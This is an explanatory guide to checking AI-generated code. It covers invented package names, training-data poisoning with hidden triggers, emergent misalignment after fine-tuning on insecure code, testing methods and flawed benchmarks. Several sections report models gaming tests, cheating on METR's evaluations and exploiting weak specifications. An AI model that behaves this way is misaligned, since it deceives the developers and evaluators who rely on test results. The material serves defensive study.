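Attacks through these names seem rare so far. About six months later, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, and one of those had carried malware. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so most of the 25 may be harmless. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

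Before installing an unfamiliar package, someone should check three things on its registry page:

1. **Does it exist?** This is quick and catches pure inventions, but it misses any name that somebody has since registered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for doubtful package names and found that half of those it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.
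2. **Who publishes it?** A link from the package to a famous project proves little, because the publisher writes that page. It is safer to start from the project's own documentation and see which name it tells people to install.
3. **Since when?** If the first upload is more recent than the model's training data, the model can't have learned about the package from them. Either the agent looked it up or somebody has registered an invented name. PyPI shows the dates of uploads, and on npm the command `npm view NAME time.created` prints the date of creation.

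It is important to check a package before installing it, because installation can already run the publisher's code. This matters more with agents, which may install packages themselves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in risk, since a flaw can then affect the developer's machine before anyone has read the code. The simplest protection is a list of approved packages and a rule that the agent must ask before adding any other.

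### Material that somebody planted

Developers collect much of their training data from public web pages, some of which anyone can edit. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material on these pages so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The model usually behaves normally unless its input contains a particular piece of text, called a trigger.

Poisoning a larger model may take no more planted documents than poisoning a smaller one, even though the documents make up a smaller share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to make the model produce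 gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up less than two tokens in every million.

Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use for theft, so the figure of 250 shouldn't be applied to every kind of attack. In a smaller experiment with a different planted behaviour, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a planted action could survive the ordinary later training of small agents, but it became very rare when the number of planted documents fell to 2,500. Both groups used models they had trained or tuned themselves, so neither result shows that anyone has done this to a commercial coding agent.

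Attackers can probably get text into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a small but useful share of text planted in public web comments would reach training collections. General damage to a model's quality, however, depends on the share of bad data, as Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* when they corrupted larger portions of the data.

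Ordinary testing is weak against a planted trigger. Even 300 trials without a failure don't test how an agent behaves when the trigger appears if none of them contained it. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, poisoned agents did as well on capability tests as unpoisoned ones. Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. The shop can run its agent in an isolated environment without customer data and require approval before the agent downloads and runs anything.

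### Insecure code that changes other behaviour

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small collection of their own examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, such as requests for advice or for its views on people, while the original model gave none.

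When the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the broader change disappeared, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

Later work supports the finding and makes it less alarming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, so it isn't limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces the behaviour to patterns inside the model and shows that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reverses it. The 20% figure also depends on the questions the researchers chose, and most answers were normal even on those questions.

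A company that fine-tunes a model on its old code faces a much milder case than the one Betley and colleagues tested, because only some of that code will be flawed. It should still scan the examples for security flaws before training. After training, it should ask the original and the tuned model the same questions. Some of these shouldn't be about code, because a coding test alone would have missed most of what Betley and colleagues found.

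### The same causes in instructions

Outdated advice persists for the same reason as the old pandas call. Many older recipes tell the cook to rinse raw chicken, but food-safety agencies now advise against it because the splashes spread bacteria. Following outdated advice like this doesn't produce an error message, so the reader has to find the date of the advice and look for a newer version from whoever is responsible for it.

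Advice can also be right for one country and wrong for another. A black wire is normally live in American house wiring but neutral in British houses wired to the old colours. Newer British wiring uses brown for live and blue for neutral. A model trained on far more American than British text may give the American answer to someone in Leeds who didn't mention the country. Mistakes with units are harder to notice, because an imperial gallon is about 20% larger than an American one and instructions call both a "gallon". Any instruction that depends on a standard, a law or a measurement should therefore name the country it applies to.

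The advice to use vinegar on the marble worktop looks like another effect of frequency. Vinegar is often recommended for limescale because it works well on common materials such as steel, so a model that repeats this advice will be right for most people who ask. The owner of an unusual worktop needs to know the exception, which appears in fewer texts. Asking the model "When would this method cause damage?" can reveal the exception, but the answer comes from the same model and still needs checking.

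Language models can make the same kind of error about rare appliances as about private software libraries. Asked how to reset an uncommon boiler, a model may describe a button that most boilers have but this one doesn't. Readers can check a button, part number or official form with the same three questions they would ask about a software package: whether it exists, who publishes the information and since when. For the boiler, they can check the manual for that exact model. A reader who can't find the button will stop, but one who finds a button with a different function may press it.

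### Checking one short script

The shop's courier sends its monthly invoice as a PDF, and the bookkeeper wants those charges added to a table of fees. A chatbot provides this script:

```python
# pip install pandas tabula
import pandas as pd
import tabula

fees = pd.read_csv("fees.csv")
tables = tabula.read_pdf("invoice.pdf", pages="all")
for table in tables:
    fees = fees.append(table)
fees.to_csv("fees.csv", index=False)
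```

The bookkeeper starts with the first line, before installing anything. Pandas is the well-known library. The name `tabula` is also on PyPI, so checking only that the package exists wouldn't reveal a problem. But the script uses `read_pdf`, and the library that provides this function is installed as `tabula-py`, according to its documentation. Raj and Sahu list `tabula` among the registered lookalikes that their detector flagged. That doesn't make it malicious, but it's the wrong package. The first line should read `pip install pandas tabula-py`. The line `import tabula` is correct, because the library's name in code differs from its name in the registry.

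Next come the calls. The bookkeeper creates a fresh environment with the current version of pandas and runs the script on copies of both files. It stops at `fees.append`, with a message that the table has no such attribute. Installing an old version of pandas would make the error go away, and an agent might try exactly that, but the shop would then depend on a version that no longer gets fixes. The better repair replaces the whole loop with one line:

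```python
fees = pd.concat([fees, *tables], ignore_index=True)
```

The script now runs, so the bookkeeper compares the result with the invoice. The old table had 200 rows and the invoice has 35 charges, so the new table should have 235 rows, and the 35 new charges should add up to the invoice total. The bookkeeper should also check the column headings. If a column is headed "Charge" in the PDF and "fee" in the shop's table, pandas will create two half-empty columns without raising an error.

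Finally, the bookkeeper runs the script a second time and gets 270 rows. The script overwrites the file it started from, so every extra run adds the same invoice again. The bookkeeper finds this fault, which is unrelated to old tutorials or missing packages, only by trying something the request didn't mention.

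## Testing generated code

The bookkeeper's comparison of the new table with the invoice was a manual test. Automated tests take seconds and can run again after every change, so many teams rely on them more than on any other check. But a passed test is evidence only about the inputs it covered, and a person or a model had to decide what the right result was.

### Five kinds of test

The online shop's corrected rule is that delivery is free if the goods cost €50 or more after vouchers, and otherwise costs €4.95. With all amounts in cents, a correct function is short:

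```python
def delivery_fee(goods, voucher):
    if goods - voucher >= 5000:
        return 0
    return 495
```

Suppose an agent writes the condition as `goods >= 5000 and voucher == 0` instead. This faulty version charges every customer who uses a voucher, even one who still pays €70 for the goods.

The shop's four existing tests are example tests, each of which checks the delivery fee for one order. Three of the orders have no voucher and total €49.99, €50.00 and €80.00, and the fourth is a €60 order with a €15 voucher. The tests catch a mistaken `>` and a function that ignores vouchers. The faulty version passes all four because the only order with a voucher should incur a delivery fee anyway.

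In a property-based test, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool checks it on hundreds of generated inputs. For example, an €80 order with a €10 voucher should cost the same to deliver as a €70 order without one, and likewise for any other amounts. The tool finds almost immediately that the faulty version breaks this rule, and nobody has to think of a basket that exposes the fault. However, some incorrect functions obey the rule, such as one that charges €4.95 on every order or one with a €40 minimum. Random inputs also tend to miss exact boundaries. If the tool picks order values evenly between €0.00 and €1,000.00, 1,000 tries have only about a 1% chance of including €50.00.

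Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to find those that make it crash or hang. If the checkout page sends an empty voucher field as text, the subtraction crashes, and fuzzing would probably find this within seconds. It would not detect the error in the faulty version, which returns the wrong fee without crashing. It would also miss the problem with a voucher of −€100, which turns a €10 order into a €110 one and makes delivery free. Fuzzing can find negative vouchers if the programmer adds a line that stops the program when it receives one.

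Comparing the new code with a reference program avoids the work of writing expected results. The shop can run last year's orders through both the new function and the bookkeeper's old spreadsheet, then look at every order where the fees differ. With the faulty version, the fees would differ for every order that was still worth €50 or more after a voucher. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both programs share, and a difference doesn't show which program is wrong. If the shop has just changed the rule, many of the differences will be intentional.

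Mutation testing checks whether the tests catch errors. A tool deliberately breaks the code, for instance by changing `>=` to `>` or the minus sign to a plus, and reruns the test suite on each broken copy, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the suite has a gap. Without the test for the €60 order, the mutant with the plus sign would pass, because adding a voucher of zero gives the same result as subtracting it. The other three tests would miss this error even though they have 100% coverage, meaning that they run every line of the function.

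The four example tests catch all the usual one-symbol mutants of this function, but they still accept a version that adds the condition `voucher == 0` instead of changing a symbol. As Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SWEPATCHTEST*, suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, but the standard mutants don't represent every kind of fault.

### What a passed test is worth

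Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, of which 700 are correct. 98% of the correct changes and 40% of the incorrect ones pass the tests.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 806 | 194 | 1,000 |

Of the 806 changes that passed, 686 are right, or about 85%. Before the tests, someone picking a change at random had a 70% chance of getting a right one, so the tests helped, but about one in seven of the changes that passed is still wrong. (In the earlier formula, e is 30% and c is 60%, so wrong changes that get through make up 12% of all 1,000. They make up 15% of the 806.)

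More generally, if a share r of the changes is right, and the tests pass a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, the share of passing changes that are right is:

r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

Passing the same tests is weaker evidence that a change is correct when the agent is less reliable. If only 500 of the 1,000 changes were correct, 71% of those that passed would be correct, compared with 98% if 950 were correct. Better tests also help. With the original 700 correct changes, a suite that passed only 10% of the incorrect ones would raise the share of passing changes that are correct from 85% to 96%.

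Coding agents rarely stop at a failed test. If an agent retries until each change passes, and every attempt has the same chances as before, about 149 of the 1,000 passing changes it delivers will be wrong. The real number could be higher, because tasks that need retries are usually harder.

### Tests that accept wrong code

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wrong code passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (about 20%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

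GPT-5 wrote the new tests, starting from the issue, the original fix and the existing tests. It first added tests for relevant lines that no existing test ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, like the `voucher == 0` version of the delivery function. If one of these patches also passed the new tests, GPT-5 added another test that the patch would fail.

Testing against wrong patches helped far more than covering more lines. GPT-5's initial tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. The extra coverage raised this to 198, and the wrong patches raised it to 251.

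Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches. Of these, 47 had wrong logic, 35 were incomplete fixes, and only one had an off-by-one error, the kind a stray `>` causes. Someone testing a current agent's code should therefore spend less time on boundaries than older advice suggests and more on cases the agent may have left out.

The 20% figure depends on the new tests being fair. The researchers corrected the tests for 53 tasks after manual inspection showed that they were tied too closely to the original fix. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if the password is stored as something else, such as a number. The researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

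### Tests that reject right code

The shop's rule doesn't specify what happens when a voucher is worth more than the goods. A test that requires a particular error message in that case is over-strict, because it will reject a function that charges €4.95, which the request also allows.

Benchmarks built from real repositories are prone to rejecting correct code, because developers originally wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct patch that uses another name fails, and a model that gets the name right may be remembering the original fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an issue that asks for a date field not to crash on a very large year. The test accepts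 only the exact result "0-0-0".

Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as over-strict only if both models judged that some such fix would fail. Earlier evidence had shown 112 tasks to be over-strict and 94 to be fair. The method flagged 100 of the over-strict tasks and 4 of the fair ones.

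To check the flags, the researchers had a model loosen the doubtful requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. That is an upper limit on the share that were correct, because looser tests also accept wrong code. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed.

Several groups have also examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. The counts are easy to misread without their denominators:

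| Source | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in Verified | 117 over-strict (23%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 in Pro | 258 over-strict (35%) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of the 500 in Verified | At least 82 flawed (59.4% of the 138) |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | All 731 in Pro | 200 broken (27.4%) according to an agent-assisted review, 249 (34.1%) according to human reviewers |
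| Dan and colleagues, 2026 | All 731 in Pro | 480 repaired or removed (66%) |

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and these were more likely than a random sample to have unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. In 49 of the 82, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 26 they checked functions that the description hadn't requested.

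After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation because about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

The 66% in the last row comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) and covers much more than over-strict tests. Of the 480 tasks, 247 had a defect in the grading software or its environment, such as a script that ran far more tests than the task needed. Another 141 had tests for requirements the instructions didn't state, 34 had insufficient tests, 22 gave away part of the solution, 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests, and 21 had other problems.

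The figure of 34 looks low beside Yu and colleagues' results. They also strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 Pro tasks, and agents' scores fell by an average of 16 points, slightly more than on Verified. The difference is partly because Dan and colleagues counted each task only under its main defect. It is also much easier to overlook a missing test, at least until a wrong patch passes, than an over-strict requirement, which someone reading the test can often see.

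Dan and colleagues also checked their repairs to the instructions by having an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution write code from the revised text alone. A repair counted only if that code passed the tests. A team can check an important request the same way, by asking a colleague to write code from it. If the colleague's solution is reasonable but fails, either the request or the test needs to change.

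### When the same model writes the code and the tests

If the shop had asked for a voucher test when the agent first misread the delivery rule, the agent might well have written one that expected free delivery on a €60 order with a €15 voucher. The original code would have passed this test, and the corrected code would later have failed it.

An agent that writes both code and tests will usually base them on one reading of the request, so errors in the two are correlated. If it writes the tests after the code, it may also copy the expected results from the code's behavior. Such tests can still catch crashes, slips and later changes that break something, but they are poor evidence that the agent understood the task. Having the same model write the tests in a new session helps only a little, because it may misread the request in the same way.

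Generated tests can be unreliable even for code that other models wrote. Lu and colleagues had 12 combinations of model and agent software write test suites for 619 difficult tasks. They ran each suite on the original bug, a reference fix and a pool of other patches, 82,579 in all. The patches came from many models, so the results don't measure the additional problem of a model testing its own code.

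The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a suite that judged every patch correctly for only 9.21% of the tasks. This standard is strict, because tasks had about 133 patches on average and a suite failed a task if it misjudged even one. A suite that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would still pass only about a quarter of such tasks.

The averages are more useful for choosing a model to write tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 88.57% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's rejected 74.12% and accepted 76.47%. At these rates, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites would accept 385 of the earlier 1,000 changes, 91% of them right, while Opus 4.8's would accept 613, 87% of them right. Changes that pass the stricter suites are slightly more likely to be right, but those suites reject about half of the right ones. An agent that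 relies on such a suite may also try to fix code that was already right.

This study counts a patch as right if it passes the benchmark's official tests, which have faults of their own. In one task, about a web server's network addresses, the issue doesn't specify the order of the addresses or call for an error when the setting is empty. Only the official tests check the order, and only GPT-5.6 Sol's test requires the error.

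### Code that satisfies the tests but not the task

A model that is trained to pass tests, or asked to make them pass, can write code that passes without doing what it was meant to do. Researchers call this reward hacking or gaming the tests.

Cheating by a model can make a test result almost impossible to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited faults in the evaluation or broke the task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

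If METR scored those attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, and if it scored them as successes, more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an agent told to make the tests pass by any means may cheat more often than one allowed to report that it couldn't finish.

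*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same problem by giving agents one set of tests and hiding another. Its 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features separately, while the hidden ones combine them in ways the specification requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap was never more than 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points in some tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so a short program isn't necessarily safe.

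Zhao and colleagues call all of this gap reward hacking, which is too strong a term. Code can also fail hidden tests because the agent attempted the task and made a mistake, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns against treating such failures alone as proof of gaming the tests. For someone about to use the code, the distinction matters less than the gap itself, because the visible tests did not reveal the problem in either case.

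### Tests that the author never sees

The best defence is a set of tests written from the requirement and hidden from the agent. Hiding the tests isn't enough by itself. SWE-bench hides its grading tests from agents, but many of those tests are still weak or too strict because each came from a particular fix.

For the delivery rule, the bookkeeper can write the hidden tests in a few minutes, before looking at the agent's code:

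| Goods | Voucher | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|
| €120.00 | None | €0.00 |
| €64.99 | €15.00 | €4.95 |
| €65.00 | €15.00 | €0.00 |
| €80.00 | €10.00 | €0.00 |
| €10.00 | €20.00 | ? |

The `voucher == 0` version, which passed all four of the shop's visible tests, fails on the €65 and €80 orders.

The tests should be stored where the agent can't read them and run on a fresh copy of the project with only the agent's proposed change added. Dan and colleagues grade patches this way so that the agent's other changes to its own machine can't affect the result. They also restrict network access while the agent works. When they blocked one frontier model's access to GitHub, it succeeded on only 237 of the 351 tasks where its earlier success was suspect.

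If a hidden test fails, the shop should explain to the agent the rule that the code broke, without showing it the test. An agent that sees the exact basket and expected fee can write code that works only for that case. Once the agent has seen a hidden test, the shop can move that test to the visible suite and write a new hidden one.

The owner should replace the question mark in the last row, because the request doesn't specify the fee for that case and the bookkeeper could only guess it. Once the owner decides, the answer should go into the request as well as the test, or the agent will have to guess too.

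## Proving that generated code meets a specification

The bookkeeper's hidden tests cover only five baskets, so the delivery function could pass them all and still be wrong for a sixth. Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that the code meets its specification on every input the specification covers. Few projects have had the resources for this. As Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code, so developers have mostly reserved formal verification for critical components such as operating system kernels and cryptography.

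Language models are making proofs much easier to produce. They have helped far less with specifications, and a proof that code meets the wrong specification looks just as convincing as a useful proof.

### How a proof covers every input

A formal specification of a function consists of a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the result. For the delivery function, the precondition might be that the goods and the voucher are both worth at least zero. The postcondition is that the fee is 0 if `goods - voucher` is at least 5,000 cents, and 495 cents otherwise. A proof that the function meets this specification wouldn't cover the voucher of −€100, because the precondition excludes it, so some other part of the program has to keep such vouchers out.

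This postcondition is almost a copy of the code, and proving it would gain the shop very little. Verification is more useful when it is easier to describe the right result than to compute it. Finding the largest order of the day is a small example:

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    i = 1
    while i < len(items):
        if items[i] > best:
            best = items[i]
        i = i + 1
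    return best
```

The precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no item in the list is larger. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this postcondition for the same problem.

The loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't go through the passes one by one. Instead it uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that `best` is one of the first `i` items and none of those items is larger. The proof has four steps:

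1. Before the loop, `i` is 1 and `best` is the first item, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of a pass. If the next item is larger than `best`, it replaces `best`, and it must also be larger than all the earlier items. Otherwise `best` stays as it is. Either way, the invariant is now true of one more item.
3. Every pass brings `i` one step closer to the length of the list, so the loop must end.
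4. When it ends, `i` equals the length of the list. The invariant now covers the whole list, which gives the postcondition.

The same four steps work for one order or a million. A program called a checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the model had written `<` instead of `>`, step 2 would fail and the checker would reject the proof.

The invariant is often the hardest part to find, because the specification doesn't mention `i` or the loop. The invariant also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Li and colleagues compare two versions of this function. The first calls itself on ever shorter lists, and its proof follows the postcondition case by case. The second is shorter and uses a library function, but its proof needs an extra statement about every possible starting value. A model that generates the code before the proof can easily produce the version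 that is harder to prove.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose the shop wants its order values sorted from smallest to largest, and someone writes the specification "the output is in order". This program meets it:

```python
def sort_orders(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the proof is valid (and very short). The specification must also say that the output contains the same items as the input, and even "the same items" needs care. If the input is 30, 10, 30, the candidates are:

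| Output | In order | Same values | Same number of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | No |
| 10, 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30, 10, 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10, 30, 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A better specification therefore has two clauses:

for every position i except the last, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

for every value v, count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Removing one clause at a time from a specification is a good way to see what each contributes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALGOVERI* for some of the hardest problems in their benchmark and confirmed that every clause ruled out some unwanted behaviour. Even with both clauses, the sorting specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes all night to sort a day's orders would still pass.

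Models can learn to exploit gaps like the empty list. Tan trained open-source models by rewarding programs that passed a verifier, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Some of that gain came from what Tan calls specification hacking, in which a model satisfies a weak specification without solving the intended problem. This resembles gaming a test suite, except that the proof is valid. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their answers after feedback, which raised the pass rate on the cleaned set from 9.7% to 31.1%.

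### Automatic solvers and written proofs

In Dafny and Verus, the programmer or model writes the precondition, the postcondition and any loop invariants next to the code. The tool turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. For `largest`, the invariant would probably be the only hint the solver needed. On harder problems the solver may run out of time, and working out which extra hint to add can be difficult.

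In Lean, the programmer or model also writes the proof, usually with some automation, and a program called the kernel checks every step. This takes more work but gives more control when the automation fails. It also requires trusting less code. Zhao and colleagues point out that the solver Dafny relies on is a very large program with a known history of bugs, whereas Lean's kernel is small.

Dafny and Verus also involve different trade-offs. Numbers in Dafny can grow without limit, and the programmer doesn't have to manage memory. Verus checks programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, where most numbers have a fixed size. A Verus proof about the shop's yearly sales would also have to show that the total never grows too large for its type. This makes the proof harder to write but brings it closer to the program that runs.

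### How much models can prove

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets the specification, a task they call vericoding. Their results from September 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. The tasks differed between Dafny, Verus and Lean, so the large gaps in results between these tools were not due to the tools alone.

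AlgoVeri allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications, in all three languages. Li and colleagues later ran newer models on its Lean version, using a system that plans the code and proof together. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reuses 423 of the Lean specifications from the vericoding benchmark. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tests a repair system on DafnyBench, where the programs are already written and mainly lack the hints that the solver needs.

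| Source | Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Vericoding benchmark, September 2025 | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Li and colleagues | AlgoVeri, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 48.1% |
| Breen and colleagues | DafnyBench | 92.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yao | 423 vericoding specifications, GPT-5.4 | Not tested | Not tested | 95.0% |

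The 27% and 95.0% results in Lean aren't directly comparable, because Yao used a subset of the tasks and allowed up to 50 model calls for each, while Bursuc and colleagues mostly allowed five attempts. The rise on AlgoVeri from 7.8% to 48.1% also reflects better models and larger budgets (up to $30 and three hours per task). Claude Opus 4.7 reached 39.0% without the joint planning, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from the new method.

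The AlgoVeri figures also exclude solutions that passed verification by cheating or by using a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions, but the share fell to 40.3% after Zhao and colleagues had another model screen out such cases.

Whole repositories are harder to verify than single functions. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues gave agents 43 Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications and up to 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. The second figure matters more to someone who wants to rely on a project, because a missing proof may mean either that the specification is difficult to prove or that the code violates it.

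Newer models seem to do much better, at least when the code already exists. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 software repositories. Claude Opus 5 completed all 100 under the benchmark's rules. But Lean has a command called `sorry` that accepts a statement without proof, and some of the repositories' existing results rely on it or on other shortcuts. When Lwin excluded proofs that depended on these, Opus 5 had 89 left in its ordinary coding tool and 96 in Lwin's system.

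### Real issues that come without a specification

All of these benchmarks give the model a finished formal specification, which the shop's owner didn't provide. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from ordinary bug reports. It covers all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof for each, in Lean and in two tools that use automatic solvers, Nagini and Velvet.

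One issue concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When a user drew a histogram as an outline, the axis didn't always stretch to fit it, so the chart cut off part of the histogram. Matplotlib had calculated the limits from a simplified set of points that left some of them out. The formal specification requires the smallest box around all the points, and it has two main parts:

- Every point lies inside the box.
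- Each of the four sides touches at least one point.

Suppose the points are (0, 0), (2, 5) and (4, 1). The correct box runs from 0 to 4 across and from 0 to 5 upwards. As with sorting, either part of the specification on its own would allow an absurd answer. A box from −100 to 100 in both directions would satisfy the first part, and a box shrunk to the single point (0, 0) would satisfy the second.

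The proof doesn't cover all of matplotlib. The corrected code calls an existing function that selects points. Ma and colleagues assume without proof, as an axiom, that this function returns the same points in the same order when told to keep every point. The corrected code then goes through the points in a loop much like the one in `largest`, but with four running values instead of one.

An agent wrote each specification after seeing the issue, the accepted fix, the old code and the tests. Each result then had to pass a series of checks, which Ma and colleagues call gates. The most important were:

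- The corrected code must verify and the old, faulty code must not. If both verified, the specification would be too weak to describe the fix.
- Most mutants of the corrected code must fail to verify.
- Models acting as auditors try to find wrong code that meets the specification, and correct code that doesn't.
- Auditors also run the real functions behind the axioms, looking for any input on which an axiom is false.
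- The verified code must agree with the real Python function on at least 100,000 generated inputs.
- The specification must not reveal more about the fix than the issue does.

Ma and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8, giving it only the issue and the repository. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks. For each of these patches, a model then tried to write a new test that the accepted fix would pass and the patch would fail. Only 58.2% of tasks had a patch that survived this audit.

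Of the 500 patches, 425 passed the tests, and 291 of those survived the audit. The audit therefore overturned 134 patches, which is 26.8% of all tasks but 31.5% of the patches that had passed. Ma and colleagues describe the 26.8% as a share of the passing patches, which understates their result.

The 31.5% figure may overstate the share of passing patches that were wrong, because the audit counts any difference from the accepted fix, even on inputs that the issue doesn't mention, and some of those differences may be harmless. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about 20% of passing patches from other agents, which may be closer to the share with real faults.

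### What a correct specification adds

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with different kinds of help. These are the shares of tasks on which the patch passed the hidden tests:

| What the agent had | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, with a specification it wrote itself | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Verifier, with the correct specification | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

The unaided agent averaged 85.0%, and writing its own specification did not improve that. With a correct specification, the average rose to about 95%. Learning which part of the code to change explained only some of this gain, since an agent given just that information reached 88.2%.

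The correct specifications also contained information that some issues lacked. In one scikit-learn issue, the user suggested capping certain thresholds at 1, but the accepted fix set the leading threshold to infinity. The specification had to include infinity, which no agent could have inferred from the issue. Ma and colleagues documented exceptions like this for 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on the tool.

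A specification in structured English raised the pass rate even further, to 97.8%. This suggests that knowing what the maintainers wanted matters more for passing the tests than having that information in a formal language. Ma and colleagues argue that the formal version is still better because 94.2% of tasks, on average, also passed a stricter check, against 80.0% with the English version. But the stricter checks differed: the formal version needed a proof and a judgement that the patch matched the proved code, while auditors searched the English version's patches for any difference from the accepted fix. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the 14-point gap comes from formality.

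To find out why the agent's own specifications didn't help, Ma and colleagues had it write specifications without a patch, then had three models audit each one. On average, 56% passed. The most common fault, found in about 42% of the specifications, was a lack of faithfulness, meaning that they didn't cover all the behaviour the task required. The next most common, at 13%, was ruling out correct code.

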